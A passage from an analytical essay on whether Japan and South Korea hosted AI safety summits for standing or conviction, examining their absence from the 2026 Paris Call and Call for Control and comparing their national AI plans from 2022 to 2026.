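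### Takaichi and the Paris Call

Seven weeks later, on 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron of France gathered about fifty leaders, AI executives and researchers in Paris and online. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

Taking part by video, Takaichi named cyberattacks and loss of control as new security challenges and said that international cooperation is essential because the effects of advanced AI cross borders, according to *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting*. She wanted discussions that would both help innovation and deal with risks. She also linked the AI summit she hoped to host to the "free and open Indo-Pacific" policy, Japan's main framework for diplomacy in the region.

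Japan's leader was now describing frontier risk far more directly than Kishida, who had named only disinformation in his message to the Seoul summit. But her audience had come to discuss frontier risk, so it was easy for her to talk about it. The half of her speech about Japan's own summit would have suited a leader seeking standing as well as one concerned about frontier risk.

The declaration she did not sign is stronger than most earlier summit texts. In the version published by the Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories say they will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with attention to cyberattacks, mass-casualty weapons and loss of control, and publish the non-sensitive results. They also promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities set or recognise, with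 oversight by those authorities and independent evaluation.

The Paris Declaration is still a political promise. The Government of the Netherlands classes it as a diplomatic statement in *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it lacks a means of enforcement. The companies promised outside testing and ways to shut their systems down, but the signatories set no shared limits on risk.

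France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed on the day, as did ten companies. One of the companies was Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up, so a Japanese developer made a promise about frontier models that its own government had not. Neither South Korea nor any Korean company signed that day. It is unclear whether a Korean official attended.

The list had grown by 30 November, when Macron said that about twenty countries had joined, according to 新浪财经 (2026), a Chinese financial news service. It did not name them, so Japan or Korea, neither of which was on the list on 9 November, could have joined by December.

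### The G7 ministers' statement of October

Between the two calls, Japan took part in a discussion of frontier risk that required much less of it. G7 digital ministers met online on 20 October under France's presidency, with the United States present. 春夏冬 reported that the meeting produced a chair's statement, which is the presidency's own summary and which no other country has to sign.

The ministers discussed almost the same dangers as those in the Paris Call: unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control, and misuse of models for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological and radiological weapons. They also discussed what developers could do about these dangers before and after releasing a model.

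The statement recommends voluntary work with developers and independent experts through existing bodies, including the Hiroshima reporting framework. Ministers considered creating a high-level group to coordinate the G7's separate work on technology, cybersecurity, finance and foreign policy if a serious incident developed quickly, but they did not decide to set it up.

Japan's communications minister, Hisayuki Fujii, called it very important for the G7 to discuss frontier models in more depth. He offered to cooperate on assessing risks and sharing information, to spread G7 values through the Hiroshima Friends Group (which had grown to 70 countries and regions by August), and to develop trustworthy AI with partners that included poorer countries. The last two offers would also extend Japan's own diplomatic projects.

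| | Call for Control, September | G7 chair's statement, October | Paris Call, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main request | Mandatory testing before release; explore an international institution | Voluntary cooperation through existing bodies | A common evaluation framework and compliance with official standards |
| Needed signatures | Yes | No | Yes |
| United States | Did not sign | Took part | Took part but did not sign |
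| Britain | Did not sign | Took part | Not among the first six |
| Japan | Did not sign | Took part and offered help | Spoke but was not among the first six |
| Korea | Did not sign | Not invited to the AI discussion | Not among the first six |

Japan was willing to discuss severe danger from AI at the G7 meeting, where the United States took part and Japan did not have to sign anything. This counts against the idea that Japan found the subject itself unwelcome. Because the meeting differed in both respects from the cases where Japan held back, it doesn't show whether the obstacle in those cases was the commitment or the lack of an American signature.

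The comparison doesn't work for Korea because France invited it only to the session on protecting young people online. Korea's absence from the AI session is therefore not evidence of what it wanted.

### How much an absent signature shows

Most countries signed neither call, but few of them had hosted an AI summit, so a fair comparison is with the ten countries whose leaders adopted the Seoul Declaration in 2024. Staying out was common even among these governments, which had earlier endorsed AI safety. By 25 September 2026, five had backed the Call for Control (Australia, Canada, France, Germany and Singapore) and five had not (Britain, Italy, Japan, South Korea and the United States).

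Britain is the clearest evidence that a missing signature does not prove indifference. It started the summit series because of frontier risk and pays more than 200 people to study it, yet it was on neither list, probably because it had a rival plan. Stanciuc reported in September that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency. After the Paris meeting, Britain still intended to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026).

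Japan may have reasoned the same way, since Takaichi used her Paris speech to promote a summit of her own. If so, both governments refused to sign partly for standing, because they wanted to keep a leading role for themselves. Britain's example shows that a government can have this motive and also be really concerned about the risk.

Absence from the first Paris list is especially weak evidence that a government lacked conviction. All six countries on the list had already backed the Call for Control, so 20 of the Call's 26 supporters, or 77%, were missing from it. Suppose a convinced government was as likely to be absent as those supporters, and an unconvinced one was certain to be absent. Absence would then be 1 / 0.77, or 1.3, times as likely for an unconvinced government as for a convinced one. An observer who initially put the chance that a government was unconvinced at 50% would raise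 it to only 57%.

This probably understates the case against Japan. Many of the Call's supporters may not have been at the Paris meeting, but Takaichi attended and spoke, so leaving without signing was more clearly a choice. The low figure is more accurate for Korea, whose attendance is unclear.

### Loyalty to the United States

American allies were free to sign the Call for Control. Of the twenty countries on its first list, eleven belong to NATO and a twelfth, Australia, has its own defence treaty with the United States. Loyalty to the United States therefore fails, in its simplest form, as an alternative to the thesis. It is still the most obvious alternative, because Washington signed neither text and both Japan and South Korea depend on it for their defence.

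A better argument is that Japan and Korea had more to lose. They have no equivalent of the European Union to back them, and both had just been through hard trade negotiations with Washington. In a joint document of November 2025, Seoul promised not to discriminate against American firms in its rules on digital services. Korea also had reason to fear losing access to the models. *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (Nam, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Ha Jung-woo, by then vice chairman of Lee's AI strategy council, warned that American export controls on the best models could return at any time. He cited the control placed on Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June.

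But Ha concluded that Korea must keep building its own AI. Fear of Washington can thus lead a government to promote domestic AI as easily as to obey Washington. It might also have made an international institution look attractive, since one could help smaller countries get independent evaluations.

Japan's record up to 2026 fits loyalty to Washington fairly well. Japan adopted much of the American list of dangers in 2023, dropped the idea of strict duties after Washington changed course, joined the G7 discussion with the Americans and stayed off the two lists they avoided. Two facts don't fit this explanation. Stanciuc reported that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris meeting, so Washington was hardly hostile to the subject. Takaichi's government was also by then drafting duties that would fall largely on American developers, which an ally acting only out of loyalty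 would avoid.

The National Assembly passed Article 32, Korea's main binding limit on frontier AI, while Biden was still president. Lee's government let it take effect a year into Trump's term, whereas a government that simply followed Washington would have delayed or weakened it. The long grace period and tiny fines may have been a way to keep the law without provoking the Americans, though complaints from Korean start-ups would have been reason enough for both.

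### Binding rules and timing

A simpler explanation for Japan's conduct in September is that it disliked binding rules. Japan had argued for flexible national rules since Takasaki, its AI law contained no penalties, and the Call asked for mandatory tests. This explanation is less convincing by November, when Japanese officials were considering enforceable duties at home, and weaker still for Korea, which already had some enforceable duties.

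Timing could account for part of the gap. The Call appeared four days after Takaichi's reshuffle, when Japan's minister for AI strategy had barely started the job. In November the review of the AI law was unfinished, and a promise in Paris of strict compliance with official standards would have prejudged it. The Paris text also seems to have changed late. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the areas needing urgent results, but the Canadian copy posted the same day does not. A cautious foreign ministry might have wanted more time to read it. These reasons do not explain an absence of months, however, and the Call for Control had been open for ten weeks by early December.

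The Paris Call is also a problem for the thesis that Japan and South Korea hosted summits mainly for standing. Its opening section credits earlier work on frontier AI, listing the Hiroshima process first and the companies' Seoul commitments second. A government that cared chiefly about its standing among rule-writers had good reason to sign a document that credited it so prominently, alongside France, Canada and the leading AI companies. Neither host signed it that day. Standing may have mattered less to them than the thesis implies, or they may have cared more about their standing in Washington than in Paris.

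The names of the countries that joined in November would help settle this. If Japan signed while the United States stayed out, loyalty would be a much weaker explanation, and the delay would look like a matter of timing.

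## Whether the later emphasis on promotion was continuity or retreat

Even if Japan and South Korea hosted the summits for standing, their later emphasis on promotion may not have been continuity. A government that wants standing follows what other states admire, and what they admired changed in 2025, when the United States turned away from AI safety, and again in 2026, when governments became alarmed at how well new models could hack.

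### From motive to conclusion

A government that opens a safety institute purely for prestige does so because the standing *s* is worth more to it than the cost *c*. Suppose *c* is 6 and *s* is 8 (the numbers are invented). If other governments lose interest and *s* drops to 3, the institute is no longer worth its cost and the government closes it. This is a retreat because the government now spends less on frontier risk, even though its motive hasn't changed. A convinced government that also puts a value *r* of 5 on reducing the risk would keep the institute open, because 3 + 5 is still more than 6.

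A government that wanted standing was therefore more likely to retreat from safety later, which is nearly the opposite of what the thesis assumes. The conclusion that there was no retreat holds for such a government only if safety kept earning it standing, or if it had never done anything about safety that was burdensome enough to be worth dropping, perhaps because it had only made speeches.

Increased promotion does not prove that a government retreated from safety, because safety's share of a budget can shrink without any cut to safety funding. Similarly, a longer chapter on robots in a strategy document can make an unchanged safety chapter look smaller. It is better to compare what each government planned to do about frontier risk before its summit, around the time of the summit, and in 2025 and 2026.

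### Japan's strategies from 2022 to 2026

The Government of Japan's *AI Strategy 2022* came out thirteen months before the Hiroshima summit. Its first objective was to protect people from disasters and pandemics. It also aimed to make Japan "the world's most capable country in the AI era" by training and attracting skilled people, to make it a "top runner" in applying AI to industry, and to lead an international network for AI research and education. Officials wanted all this to improve Japan's "international presence". The strategy discussed cybersecurity and responsible AI, but it mostly presented AI as a way to respond to crises rather than a possible cause of them.

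A month before the summit, the ruling Liberal Democratic Party's *The AI White Paper* (2023) also put developing and using AI ahead of regulating it.

The government's expert council, the AI Strategic Council, reversed that order in May 2023. Its *Tentative Summary of AI Issues*, the official English summary of its paper, puts leadership on international rules first, followed by risks, the use of AI, and then AI development. Compared with this paper, the later plans look like a retreat because they put use and development ahead of governance.

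However, the experts were writing days after the summit and wanted to support the Hiroshima process, so they had a reason to begin with rules. They also asked for little, since developers, providers and users would assess their own risks first, and the government would help design a further framework if one proved necessary.

| Document | What comes first | Frontier risk | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
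| AI Strategy, April 2022 | Disasters, then skills and industry | Cybersecurity in general | Baseline |
| Expert council's paper, May 2023 | Leadership on international rules | Weapons instructions and cyberattacks | Added generative AI and rule-making |
| Draft report on AI law, December 2024 | Balancing innovation and risk | Mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks | Dropped special rules for the largest models |
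| First Basic Plan, December 2025 | Using AI, then developing it | Cyberattacks, in a list of risks | Added a target for doubling the safety institute's staff |
| Second Basic Plan, July 2026 | The same | Autonomous cyberattacks and mass-casualty terrorism | Added advance evaluation of frontier models and a review of the AI law |

Takaichi's cabinet adopted the Government of Japan's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025) on 23 December 2025, two months after she took office. The plan's goal is to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world". Its four policies are, in order, to use AI, create it, make it more trustworthy and collaborate with it. Its short passage on risk includes hallucinations, bias, copyright infringement, environmental damage and cyberattacks. Cyberattacks are the only national security risk mentioned. The passage omits loss of control and mass-casualty weapons,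 although the government's own advisers had warned about weapons a year earlier.

The order of the chapters is weak evidence of what Takaichi wanted. The cabinet has to write the plan under a law for promoting AI research, development and use, which parliament passed under Ishiba. Any prime minister would probably have put promotion first in such a plan.

The first plan to clearly prioritize promotion also set the safety institute's first target for growth. It called for immediately doubling the institute's staff, which was the plan's most concrete safety measure.

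### What the cabinet added in July 2026

The second plan keeps the four policies in the same order, so the two plans are easy to compare. Each chapter ends with a numbered list of measures, and counting them shows roughly where the government added work.

| Chapter | Measures in December 2025 | Measures in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI | 15 | 18 |
| Developing AI | 17 | 26 |
| Governing AI | 12 | 17 |
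| Work, skills and society | 19 | 19 |
| Total | 63 | 80 |

Governance measures increased by 42%, while measures for using and developing AI increased by a combined 38% (from 32 to 44). Governance's share of all measures rose from 19% to 21%. These figures don't support the idea that promotion was displacing safety, although they count a large programme and a minor guideline equally, and the governance chapter covers deepfakes and exports as well as dangerous models.

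Several of the additions concern frontier risk directly. The Cabinet Office wants ministries' rules to draw on the safety institute's evaluations, and it wants a way to share information in a crisis. Police and other agencies are to prepare for terrorism that uses AI, including attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A cybersecurity package called Project YATA-Shield covers warnings to operators of critical infrastructure and checks on government systems.

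The cabinet also dropped the numerical target for the institute's staff from the second plan, promising only to recruit more technical experts, and removed hallucinations and bias from the discussion of risks. Neither plan names loss of human control as a danger, though in the second the cabinet wants developers to design control functions into their models.

### Why Japan dropped its rules for large models

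Japan's interest in regulating frontier AI peaked in early 2024, after its G7 presidency. That February, ruling-party members published a draft law aimed specifically at "frontier AI models", according to the Tokyo law firm Atsumi & Sakai (2024). Reuters' *Japan’s ruling party pushes for AI legislation within 2024, Nikkei reports*, citing a Japanese newspaper, reported that the party's project team hoped for a law with penalties before the end of the year. The team wanted to address disinformation and infringement of rights, much the same problems Kishida named in his speeches.

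The government also considered the idea. Hiroki Habuka notes in CSIS's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation* that a Cabinet Office team recommended rules for large foundation models in May 2024. By February 2025 a government study group had rejected rules that singled out such models. The government had retreated from its earlier proposal, although the rules had never been in force.

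The softer tone began before Ishiba replaced Kishida in October 2024, so the change of leader does not explain how it started. On 1 August, Kishida had already said that any new legislation would be friendly to innovation and business, according to Japan Up Close (2024). His remark did not rule out duties for the largest developers, since a law of that kind could still have included them.

Masaaki Taira's career is also hard to reconcile with this explanation, because the emphasis changed even where the same person was involved. He led the party team whose members wrote the February 2024 draft. *Japan's light-touch regulatory plans back 'most AI-friendly nation' ambitions* (Sakamaki, 2025) reports that a year later, as digital minister, he was promoting the goal of making Japan "the world's most AI-friendly nation".

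Habuka gives more weight to Trump, who repealed Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. The dates show that this can be only part of the answer. The draft *Interim Report* of the AI Strategic Council / AI Institutional Study Group dates from 27 December 2024, more than three weeks before the inauguration, and still describes Biden's order as current American policy. The study group could not have been copying a repeal that had not yet happened, though it could have anticipated one, because Trump had promised it and had won the election in November.

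Habuka also cites the ruling party's loss of its majority in October 2024, which made an ambitious law harder to pass, and the difficulty of assessing the safety of advanced models, which contributed to the study group's more cautious stance. Public opinion was not the cause, since 77% of Japanese respondents in a survey the study group cited thought AI needed regulation, and only 13% thought they could use it safely under existing rules.

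The American turn had less effect on Japan's safety institute. Washington removed the word "safety" from its own institute's name in June 2025, but Japan kept the word and six months later ordered its institute to double its staff. Japan therefore probably wasn't simply following the United States. It may still have been seeking approval from other respected states, as it chose a British benchmark.

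### Why attention to risk returned in 2026

The December plan was supposed to last about a year, but the cabinet replaced it after less than seven months. Jiji Press' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* (2026) links the revision to rapid technological change, including the launch of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. According to Computer Weekly, Anthropic said the model could find and exploit thousands of previously unknown software flaws with little human guidance.

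By 13 May Takaichi had ordered urgent measures to protect critical infrastructure (The Star, *Japan to urgently develop cybersecurity measures due to threats from advanced AI*, 2026). The government released its draft revision on 19 June and adopted the final text on 14 July. The Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* also says that officials had Mythos in mind when they drafted the warning about cyberattacks.

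This could have been a response to the hacking itself, a sign of conviction, or an attempt to please a foreign audience that had become interested in safety again.

A wish to impress other governments does not explain the timing well. Takaichi's May order concerned Japanese infrastructure and came four months before Norway and Finland published their call for control of frontier models. Other governments were already worried about Mythos that spring, and Japan may have noticed. But a government trying to impress them would more likely have started with a declaration than with checks on its own computer systems.

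Japan soon sought standing on the new subject too, though. In December the cabinet had wanted Japan to lead international discussions of AI governance in general. In July it added an aim to "take the lead" on governing the most capable frontier models.

The revision is consistent with a reaction to events. It discusses cyberattacks, the danger that had just become obvious, far more than weapons, and it never mentions loss of control by name. Officials were preparing to use frontier models at least as much as to restrain them. The phrase "highly capable frontier AI" appears eleven times in the English translation. Six uses refer to a tool for finding software flaws or strengthening defences, four to something whose risks need evaluation or governance, and one to chips.

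A government that reacts to events may still be sincere, however, because new evidence can convince it. The decision to double the institute's staff came before Mythos, so Takaichi's government had some interest in testing models before the alarm. The duties that officials drafted in November also covered models that could help with mass-casualty terrorism, a danger beyond the one that had prompted the revision. Events most likely determined the timing and produced a real but still narrow concern.

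The thesis's conclusion is about half right for Japan. Promotion was already a priority in 2022 and has stayed one, so its prominence in 2025 was not a new direction. Japan has also not retreated on frontier risk compared with 2023, the summit year. Its leaders now name more severe dangers, it spends more on testing, and it had no binding limits in 2023 to repeal. But the government did retreat between the spring of 2024 and early 2025, when it gave up proposed rules for the largest models. That episode contradicts the thesis's claim that there was nothing to abandon. The thesis also gives no reason to expect the growth in safety work that followed.

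### A rank behind the United States and China

Japan plans to declare that it aims to be the leading AI nation after the United States and China, which helps show the kind of standing its government now seeks.

*Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* reports that on 25 November the government showed the ruling party an outline of the economic security sections of the documents that will contain the goal, and that the party broadly approved it. The outline calls for less reliance on other countries' AI, heavy investment in automated driving and physical AI, and technology that other countries cannot do without. As reported, it relies on technology to reach the goal and gives no role to writing rules. The Chinese financial news service 新浪财经, relaying the newspaper Global Times, adds that Japan wants a leading role in the Indo-Pacific, but the one-sentence item does not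 specify whether that role would be in technology, security or rules.

The goal is closer to the 2022 strategy, which used the phrases "most capable country" and "top runner", than to the 2023 paper, which put leadership on rules first. One explanation is that writing rules suited Japan in 2023, when it held the G7 presidency but had few large models of its own. By 2026 the government was spending heavily on AI for robots and could also hope to rank high in technology.

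In the July plan, Japan's cabinet still promises to lead rule-making and international standardisation, and it plans to host a summit. Habuka, in CSIS's *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action*, explores whether Japan could become a "trusted nexus" between fragmented national approaches to AI governance. Japan's industrial and rule-making ambitions can also support each other, because a country that supplies essential parts has more influence in negotiations over standards. In the plan, the cabinet itself links stronger technology and supply chains to greater "negotiating power".

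The goal may owe as much to security as to prestige. In May, the ruling Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) had already made dependence a central theme, arguing for a shift from "Sovereign AI" to "AI Sovereignty". The cabinet uses the second term to mean being able to choose and run trustworthy AI without relying too heavily on any one country or company. That ability would be of practical benefit to Japan even if it did not raise the country's standing with other governments.

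The November goal therefore shows that Takaichi's government cares about how Japan ranks in AI capability, but it is weak evidence that Kishida launched the Hiroshima process to gain authority over rules. The outline also covers only economic security, where technology and supply chains are the expected topics, and that may be why it does not mention rules.

### Korea's plans under Yoon and Lee

South Korea is competing with Japan for third place. It set this goal before Japan did and kept it after a change of president.

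In its Digital Strategy of September 2022, twenty months before the Seoul summit, the science ministry promised "the world's best AI infrastructure", including special chips, supercomputers and very large models. Ramage puts the funding at about $228 million for new AI technology through 2026 and $770 million for AI chips. The strategy also included Korea's hope of playing a central role in AI norms from 2023. The plan thus already combined promotion and rule-setting, with most of the detail on promotion.

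In April 2024, six weeks before the summit, Yoon pledged $6.9 billion for AI by 2027 along with the top-three goal. The two sums cover different things, but the increase is too large for that difference to explain all of it. Korea was expanding promotion before its safety summit met, so the expansion cannot have been a reaction to a later loss of interest in safety.

The National Assembly's priorities were similar. Lawmakers advanced six AI bills between 31 May and 4 July 2024, the first nine days after the summit. Four had titles that combined developing AI or its industry with securing trust in it. The AI Basic Act they passed in December kept both aims and added the duties on the largest models.

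Another Korean summit that year did address severe risk. In September 2024, 61 countries at the Seoul meeting on military AI endorsed a text whose aims include keeping terrorists and other non-state groups from using AI to obtain weapons of mass destruction. Like the Seoul ministers' statement, this shows what Korea was willing to endorse alongside other countries.

President Lee's government drew up its own AI action plan for 2026 to 2028. The plan is meant to embed AI across the country and society, according to Jin-ho Lee's *South Korea finalises AI action plan to advance into global top three*. The president's AI committee approved the plan together with a redesign of the government's information systems and K-Moonshot, a programme to speed up science with AI.

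| Plan | What comes first | Rules and safety | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Strategy, September 2022 | AI infrastructure and chips | A central role in international norms | Baseline |
| Yoon's initiatives, April to September 2024 | A place in the top three | Safety technology, a safety institute and a subcommittee on trust | Added the top-three goal and the institute |
| AI Action Plan, 2026 to 2028 | AI throughout society and a place in the top three | Duties on frontier developers under a separate law | Added K-Moonshot and new government systems |

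The items reported from the committee's meeting are all about using or organising AI, and none is about severe harm. But news reports often leave out the less exciting parts of a long agenda, so this is weak evidence that the government removed anything on safety.

The change of president probably affected the scale of promotion more than its direction. Lee came from the opposing party and took office after Yoon's removal, so he had good reason to drop Yoon's slogans. Instead, he kept the top-three goal and spent far more on it. The goal is therefore unlikely to have been Yoon's personal project, and it is reasonable to treat Lee's policy as a continuation of Yoon's.

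The change in American policy had little effect on Korea's binding rules, since Lee's government kept the duties on frontier developers that the National Assembly had passed while Biden was president.

Korea's plans also show less alarm about hacking than Japan's. Japan rewrote its chapter on risk in response to Anthropic's Mythos models, but Ha Jung-woo saw the American export controls on those models as another reason to build Korean AI. Korea may have strengthened its cyber defences too, but Ha's response fits a government that sees dependence on foreign AI as the more urgent problem.

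The finding for Korea is closer to the thesis than the finding for Japan. Korea put promotion first before the summit, during the summit year and afterwards, under two presidents, neither of whom made severe harm from frontier models a main theme. Nothing indicates that Korea weakened its statements on frontier risk or its requirements for developers, and its legal duties are stricter than any it had in May 2024. "Continuity" is therefore a fair description of Korea's promotion policy, but it fits safety policy less well, because Korea added a safety obligation that a government interested only in standing could have left out, and because a cut to its safety institute's budget could still turn out to have been a retreat.
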